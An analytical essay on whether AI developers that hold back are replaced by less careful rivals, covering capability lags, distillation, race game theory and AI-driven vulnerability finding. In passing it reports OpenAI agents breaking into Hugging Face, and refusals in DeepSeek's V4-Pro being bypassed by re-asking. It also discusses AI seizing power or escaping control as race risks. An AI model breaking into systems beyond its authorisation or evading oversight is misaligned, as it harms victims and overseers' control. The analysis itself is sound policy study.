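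Tests of models partly support the claim that a less careful developer would take its place. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but that asking again got around the refusals. A developer that publishes its weights also can no longer monitor or ban users, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Government oversight may not make up for these weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

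The advantage is less clear for loss of control. OpenAI is in the better-graded group, but its agents broke into Hugging Face, which defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. However, incidents are an imperfect measure of carefulness. More capable models can cause more kinds of incidents, and a company that monitors its systems closely will find and publish more of them than one that doesn't, so a rival's clean record may only reflect a lack of monitoring.

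So the gap between *r* and *q* is probably large when the worry is misuse and the rival publishes its weights. It may be close to zero when the worry is loss of control and the rival is another leading American company.

### Does its presence speed up the others?

A careful developer can speed up its rivals without meaning to. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay competitive, including by copying ideas. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power. Just knowing that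 something is possible can persuade others to work on it.

Many of the most notable ideas have come from the companies with the most computing power, so if a leading company left, the field would lose some future discoveries. Rivals would then advance more slowly, and safety researchers would have more time. In the condition above, *q′* would fall below *q*.

How much one company's departure would slow AI progress depends on who is left. If that company had made all the discoveries, progress could slow a great deal. But when several companies are at the frontier, the others will make many of the same discoveries a little later. The departing company's engineers may also go to work for its rivals, and its chips may end up in the rivals' data centres. A company would avoid some of this if it moved its people and chips to shared safety research, as Carlsmith suggests.

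A careful company may also make others safer by publishing safety methods or making caution a selling point, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". If so, leaving raises *q′*. No leading company has left the frontier for good, so there is no case from which to measure the net effect. In the illustration, leaving has to reduce the others' risk by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, which seems a lot to expect when only one company among four or five leaves. A reduction that large is more plausible if the company is far ahead and everyone copies its discoveries.

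### How far behind are the rivals?

The leading AI developers are very close in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, the best models from Google and Anthropic scored between 156 and 157, and Meta's best scored 155. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta equals about three and a half months of progress, and the margins of error on these scores overlap.

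In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured in two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic limited its model to trusted access, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April. These events don't show that the two models were equally good at hacking or that OpenAI released its model because Anthropic held back. But a plan to keep such abilities scarce for a year would have needed OpenAI's cooperation from the start.

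Chinese developers and developers that publish their models' weights are further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, have estimated the gap for particular models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gathers the group's own results.

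| Source | Models and abilities | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| The Decoder on CAISI's test, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields including cybersecurity | About 8 months |
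| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Sources disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had since shrunk. CAISI thinks the general gap between American and Chinese models is widening, while an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. The Decoder says CAISI probably has a political agenda. Epoch's October figure is the newest and falls at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch and AISI used different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap has grown since July.

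All of these figures are backward-looking. A four-month lag means that open models now score what closed models scored four months ago, not that they will reach today's frontier in four months. For someone deciding whether to hold back a new model, how long open models will take to match it matters more. In May the gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which would take about seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

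The time rivals take to catch up is also counted from a model's release. A company that keeps a model to itself has already had it for some time, and rivals may not know what there is to copy.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the ability in question. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. On the benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish, it beat Claude Fable 5 in 12 cases out of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

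Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, however. AISI and CAISI tested it together, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results. One test measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models, which the testers ran without their safeguards, scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

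Kimi K3 is therefore weaker evidence against Amodei's estimate than the general benchmarks suggested. But a model can be well behind and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once it was given access to their networks. It also helped with attacks without objecting.

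### GPT-2

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released larger versions in stages. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing power. They made the replacement argument themselves, saying their work was not unique, and added that releasing the model would help people defend against machine-written text. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

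Two recent graduates took only about six months to copy GPT-2 and release their version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a version and announced that he would release it, but changed his mind in June after discussing it with OpenAI and others. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly replacements arrive than of how much damage they do. Training a frontier model today also costs far more than two graduates could raise.

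### How much does distillation explain?

Some followers catch up by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's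 breakthroughs.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the saving in computing power was more than a hundredfold on a math test but only severalfold on a graduate-level science test. Savings on a single test can mislead, because developers can tune a model for that test. Student models also lose much of the original's ability as they shrink. R1 scored 80% on a set of competition problems, its 32-billion-parameter student 73%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 29%. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes additional computing power.

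Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3. It attributes Moonshot's success to doing well-known things well, with better data, methods and training environments. Outsiders can't see Moonshot's training data, so they have to infer this from how good the model is at a wide range of tasks.

The more followers depend on distilling leading models, the weaker the argument that they will replace a developer that holds back, because they can't distil a model they can't use. Epoch notes that leading companies could slow their rivals by keeping their strongest models private or limiting them to selected customers. If Interconnects is right about Kimi K3, withholding a model would slow such rivals much less. They would lose the chance to study it but would go on training at nearly the same pace.

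### Catching up with a leader that waits

A rival can also catch up without copying, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given level of ability requires. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the requirement halves about every 8 months. If the leader stops, a rival with a tenth of its computing power catches up once the requirement has fallen to a tenth, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A rival with a hundredth of the computing power needs twice as long, about four and a half years.

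The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the 27 months could be anything from 17 to 47. Later work suggests that small actors may need longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 to a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power. It concludes that methods for small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. A pause could also slow research, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, but AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

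Cheaper hardware also helps the rival catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models a system's performance as a function of the money a developer spends on computing power. Performance per dollar rises as chips deliver more computation per dollar and as better methods get more performance from each computation. The amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. Combined with a halving every 8 months of the computation a given ability requires, this makes the cost of that ability halve every 6 months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's *money* then needs about 20 months to match it.

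Even that assumes a rival that never increases its budget. The largest training runs had been doubling in size every six months or so since 2010. A rival that kept up that pace, starting from a tenth of the leader's computing power, would draw level with a stationary leader in about 11 months:

| What the rival has | What improves during the wait | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the computing power | Methods only | About 53 months |
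| A tenth of the computing power | Methods only | About 27 months |
| A tenth of the money | Methods and chip prices | About 20 months |
| A tenth of the computing power | Methods, and training runs that double in size every 6 months | About 11 months |

A tenth of the leaders' computing power is a realistic figure for some of the followers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, a shorter lag than even the fastest row of the table would imply. Copied ideas and distillation may explain some of the difference, and the best-equipped Chinese companies have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

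The calculation applies only to a leader that stops training. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given ability the *access effect*, and the increase in ability available for a given budget the *performance effect*. Normally both operate at once, so small developers reach the abilities that large ones had earlier, while the large ones advance further. A leader that stops training no longer benefits from the performance effect, but its rivals still benefit from the access effect. A leader that withholds its models but continues training keeps its lead, which may be why companies find this kind of restraint much easier to accept.

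Judging by the lags above, a developer that uses up its lead by holding back would gain about three extra months for safety work before its closest rival catches up. It would have more than twice as long before followers that are seven months behind catch up, but only if the rivals in between wait too.

### What happens when a pause ends?

If every developer observes a pause, a less careful one can't take another's place while it lasts. The worry then is overhang, the progress that builds up when people go on making chips and inventing methods that they aren't allowed to use at full scale. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once. Grace lists a related objection among the common reasons for not slowing down: the faster people work on AI now, the smoother its progress will be, and smoothness may matter more than extra time.

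If large training runs were limited for two years while chip-making and research continued at the rates above, the computing power needed for a given result would halve three times, to an eighth, and each dollar would buy twice as much computing power. When the limit ended, the same budget would go 16 times as far as it did two years earlier. Without the limit, developers would have used those gains in several steps, and could have learned from each system before building the next. Carlsmith shares a version of this concern, that a sudden release of built-up progress would hurt a society that had not adapted to it.

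Stored-up progress can make AI jump to the level it would have reached without a pause, but it can't by itself push AI past that level. Developers would still have had two more years for safety research, though they would have missed out on experience with the systems in between. How much that matters depends on how much safety research requires those systems.

The stockpile is also unlikely to grow at full speed. Companies have less reason to buy chips that they can't use for large training runs, though they may still want them to run existing models. Researchers who can't run large experiments will probably discover less. The objection applies more to a limit on training alone, which leaves the chip factories running, than to a limit on chip production, which would reduce the stockpile directly.

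A pause may also end with more developers near the front than when it began. By the calculation above, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could almost catch up in two years if it cheated or never joined the pause. The leader's larger stock of chips would help it pull ahead again once it resumed training, but it would face a tighter race for a while.

Much therefore depends on how the pause ends. Carlsmith prefers a system of stages in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and limits on computing power tighten as methods improve. Developers would then gradually use the progress stored up during the pause. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race suddenly resumes unaltered. The staged system only works while the body that sets the stages keeps its authority. If a pause collapsed because one side withdrew,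 all the stored-up progress would be released at once.

Almost none of this applies to a company that pauses alone. Its rivals use new chips and methods as soon as they get them, so very little accumulates. Its main problem is that its closest rival may be only three months behind.

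## How does one side's restraint change what its rivals do?

When a company or country slows down, a rival may use the time to overtake it, or may slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such a race, and they lead to very different advice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should go for the stag if they expect the other to, and otherwise chase hares.

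If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a country that holds back just loses ground, unless something like an enforced treaty changes the rewards. If it is a stag hunt, two countries that trust each other can both hold back without enforcement, because neither gains by rushing ahead.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both sides. If one were added, the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

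### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To work out what each side should do, we can value a world led by your country at 1, extinction at 0, and a world led by the rival at *v*, between 0 and 1. If neither rushes, the resulting world is worth the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2.

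If the rival rushes, being first is worth 0.5 to you, while letting the rival be first is worth 0.4*v*, which is at most 0.4. Rushing is therefore your better choice, even if you might not win.

If the rival waits, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* exceeds about 0.11. So waiting is also better for you, unless you think a world led by the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction. If both countries see it this way, they are in a stag hunt.

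Here are your payoffs if *v* is 0.5 and each side has an even chance of winning a race:

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With these numbers, waiting is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to wait. That threshold falls to 16% if *v* is 0.9 and rises to 84% if *v* is 0.2. So a stag hunt between hostile countries still takes a great deal of trust.

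Some people would put *v* below zero, because they think a world led by the rival would be worse than extinction. They should rush regardless of what the rival does. If both sides have a *v* between −0.8 and 0.11, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side rushes although both would prefer that neither did. A country with a *v* below −0.8 prefers the race even to mutual restraint. A country with a negative *v* also has no reason to want its rival's AI to be safe, since it would rather the rival's project killed everyone than succeeded.

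Both countries can also end up rushing if just one of them doesn't believe in the risk. A country that sees no danger thinks rushing ahead of a patient rival is worth 1, so it rushes for any *v* below 1. Its rival does believe in the risk, but does better to rush too because the first country is certain to rush. Carlsmith notes that a country that sees no danger may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

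Two countries could agree that the danger is real and still both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If waiting cut that to 3%, the same proportional reduction as in Carlsmith's example, a country whose rival was waiting would wait too only if its *v* were above about 0.75.

The example can also be too pessimistic about restraint, because it assumes that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that both countries rush, both systems get built, and the two risks are independent. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If you have a 50% chance of leading the surviving world, you do better to wait even when your rival rushes, as long as *v* is above a third.

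### How careful can a racer afford to be?

Real developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

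Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team also adds a risk of ε/*n* from the cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the added risk when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

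When *μ* and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the risk.

In this version, a team that drops out makes everyone safer, because the remaining teams are under less pressure to cut corners. Going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. The argument that a less careful developer will take the departing team's place does not apply here, because all the teams are equally careful to begin with.

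Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. Take two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because a leader skimps on safety when it sees that the other team is close behind.

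Later models differ on whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that when two states learn this about each other, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In their model, sharing the information lowers the overall risk unless a small lead is likely to decide the race.

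*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a further reason to favour openness. In its model, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' maximum. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The companies care only about those profits.

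If the danger is low enough, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and racing flat out forever is no longer stable. In between, either pattern can last, much as in the stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then has to resume racing because the rival never slowed. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival does slow down, both settle into a permanently safe pace. The numbers are illustrative, but under this logic restraint doesn't have to be a huge gamble.

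Secrecy undermines this cooperation because AI companies have internal models that rivals can't see. In the middle range, a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices, so cooperation may survive only if companies release models soon after building them. Since real developers watch one another and change their plans, this analysis seems a better guide to openness than one in which everyone chooses once.

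### Safety advances and close races

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how making a technology safer can increase the danger. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each step a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk.

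In one example with fairly mild enmity, the states can hold back from deploying at full strength if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy at full strength. A safety advance that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes companies *more* willing to hold back. In their model, safety research lets a patient company advance faster without danger, so it gives up less by not racing. Stafford and colleagues model a different and more worrying kind of progress, which makes a reckless option more attractive by making it slightly safer, though it is still a gamble.

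A leader that holds back lets others catch up, and Stafford and colleagues argue that this can lower or raise the danger, depending on the state that is behind. If that state is hostile and reasonably capable, it may cut corners on safety because it has no other way to win. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. But a state that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win by cutting corners, waits until it has caught up before deploying, so closing the gap raises the danger.

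Whether letting a rival catch up is dangerous depends largely on how much the rival minds losing. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. States might also strike a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Burning a lead

A leader that uses its lead to improve safety slows down only as far as it can without being overtaken. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams.

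Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. To win, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make racing worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it has no reason to cut that far. If the enmity were 1, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the same lead allows twice as much safety when the rival minds losing half as much.

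A leading American company may be only about three months ahead of its rivals, and it can use up that lead only once. If each new generation of AI needed an extra month of safety work, the lead would be gone after three generations.

The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, which is hard when rivals keep their best models private. It could lose that lead suddenly if a rival stole its model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from doing this.

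A slowdown may also encourage the country behind to gamble. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, one possible outcome, called "subversion", is that the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The country behind is less afraid and sees a chance to overtake, so it races.

The need for a lead can become a reason to race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US government project to win the race and then control AI development worldwide. The project would have to stay ahead and turn better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else, while avoiding war with the countries it was leaving behind, loss of control over its own systems, and an authoritarian power grab through the project. They conclude that the plan is unacceptably dangerous and favour an international halt. Even with a lead, the people in charge would have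 to stop racing just when victory seemed close.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, is against a country's own interests. They start from their opponents' picture of the race, a prisoner's dilemma, and change the payoffs one at a time. Only the order of the numbers matters:

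| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An AI race could end in catastrophe in many ways. An AI might seize power, but even a perfectly obedient one could help a small group do so, or lead a rival to start a war for fear of falling too far behind. If both sides used AI to find or attack nuclear weapons, each could also fear losing its ability to retaliate. Technical work on making AI obey its developers would address only the risk of an AI seizing power. A race also leaves less time for treaties and laws, and AI progress can speed those up only so much.

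The first country with AGI may need to be far ahead of all the others to dominate them, though people who favour racing usually assume that being first is enough. Its rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing its models or attacking its data centres. A very rapid acceleration in AI progress might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

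These two changes are not enough to make holding back the better choice. In the third row, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. Only the final change turns the race into a stag hunt, so the argument depends heavily on cooperation being possible and valuable.

The last column never changes either, so racing is still the better choice in the table against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on that case, partly because extinction may be so bad that the table understates the harm of a race. They argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

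### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

The most serious objection to restraint by democracies is that authoritarian governments might take the lead in the meantime, then use AI to gain power that nobody could take back. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Democracies could lose ground by regulating their own companies while others don't. They could also lose ground under a treaty, if the pause let others catch up or if safety inspections exposed the leader's technical secrets.

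In the example above, people who fear permanent dictatorship have a low *v*. Someone who puts it at 0.05, below the threshold of 0.11, should want their country to rush even if the rival waits. Dictatorship is probably still better than extinction, as people often reply, but that only means *v* is above zero, not that it is above 0.11.

A better reply is that nobody may be able to control superintelligence. If so, whoever builds it will lose control of it, which makes an authoritarian victory much less likely than it looks. But ignoring the danger of such a victory would take great confidence in that prediction, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can safely do so.

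How much restraint helps rivals depends heavily on its form. An agreement that froze every country in place would preserve a democracy's lead as long as everyone kept to it, while a ban that applied only at home would use up that lead. The objection that restraint gives up the lead is much weaker when one American company holds back and another takes its place.

The other side can reason the same way. A Chinese official who fears American domination also has a low *v*, which is likely to fall further the more American politicians talk about winning.

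Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could calm that fear. They use "restraint" in a different sense from the one used so far. The United States would keep building powerful AI but show that it would never use it to threaten another country's survival. Their main aim is to make a frightened rival less likely to start a war. The United States set a partial precedent in the Cold War, when it sometimes put stability ahead of the ability to win in designing its nuclear forces. In Carlsmith's example, if a rival believed such a promise, its *v* would rise, perhaps by enough to make waiting worthwhile.

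Such a promise is hard to make believable. A government could stake its reputation on it in public, but the rewards of breaking it might be enormous, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary. Leaders also change, and so do the intentions of people who find themselves with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest suggest that making the threatening uses of AI difficult or impossible would be more convincing, although some ways of doing that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Still, the promise may not have to be completely convincing, because a rival that already doubts whether AI could bring total dominance might need only a little reassurance.

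### Do rivals respond in practice?

There is very little direct evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. One of the people who copied GPT-2 decided not to publish the copy, and GPT-5.5 was sold while Mythos Preview was in limited release, but neither case shows what a leading company would do if a rival stopped training.

Anthropic's call for a slowdown in September 2026 got a warmer response. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. This suggests that company leaders see some shared interest in holding back, which a stag hunt requires. But supporting a slowdown requires almost no sacrifice until somebody slows down, and Anthropic released a stronger model two months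 after its call.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more likely to see a pause as being in their interest, because fear of AI is growing. They cite expert statements and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Their model requires both the American and Chinese governments to be afraid. The poll is some evidence of how American voters feel, but it isn't evidence of how the Chinese government does.

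*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. It cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that likewise found no sign of such a race in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on its investment. However, the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If China isn't racing, the claim that it will race whatever the United States does looks weaker. But the United States hasn't held back, so nobody has seen how China would respond if it did.

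Governments have been unsure before about how a rival would respond to restraint. In 1949, advisers to the US government disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would hold back if America declined to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the bomb without testing whether the Soviets would hold back.

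## Does withholding cyber capabilities hold back defenders?

Attackers and defenders of software both start by looking for flaws, so an AI model that reads code well can help either of them. The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack before anyone closes it, while the defender has to write a fix, called a patch, and get it onto every machine that runs the program.

Slow repair favours attackers, because they can exploit a known flaw until users install the patch. A few maintainers can protect everyone who runs a popular program, but a company's private software gets safer only if someone at that company looks for its flaws. A small hospital has some protection because skilled hackers are scarce and have more lucrative targets. It loses that protection if AI can do the hackers' work cheaply.

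### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. They used contest success functions, formulas that convert the two sides' investments into their chances of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

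Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the chance that a given flaw lets the attacker in is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%. If the defender repairs only half of what it finds, the chance is *p* × (1 − *p*/2), which keeps rising until *p* reaches 100%.

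| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in if the defender repairs all it finds | Attacker gets in if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

So better tools for finding flaws eventually favour the defender, but only if repairs keep up with discoveries. The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. This is a reason to give defenders the model that attackers are likely to have rather than a weaker one.

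Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that their result may help explain the effects of AI that essentially scales up existing abilities, and AI that searches code for flaws fits that description. Nobody knows how close defenders are to the point where more investment starts to help them. But in spring 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, so defenders had probably missed many other flaws.

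### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the trusted access programme it launched for defenders. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

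Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who would not release them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also had commercial reasons. Mint (2026) calls the plan sensible but points out that participants will eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its predecessor. Mint adds that the US government could lose from a successful Project Glasswing, which would fix some of the undisclosed flaws the government has long hoarded to use against its adversaries.

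Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details. Mozilla's results count against his claim, although the two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model. Most of the outside tests that Anthropic cites measure how well a model can carry out attacks, so they don't settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws.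 If Schneier is right, defenders without access to Mythos lost little, because they could have used a public model.

### More flaws than anyone can repair

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows how far the results had got by 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
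|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the candidate flaws. The share of reported flaws patched was similar in May, when they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Many reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher. But Anthropic conceded in May that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

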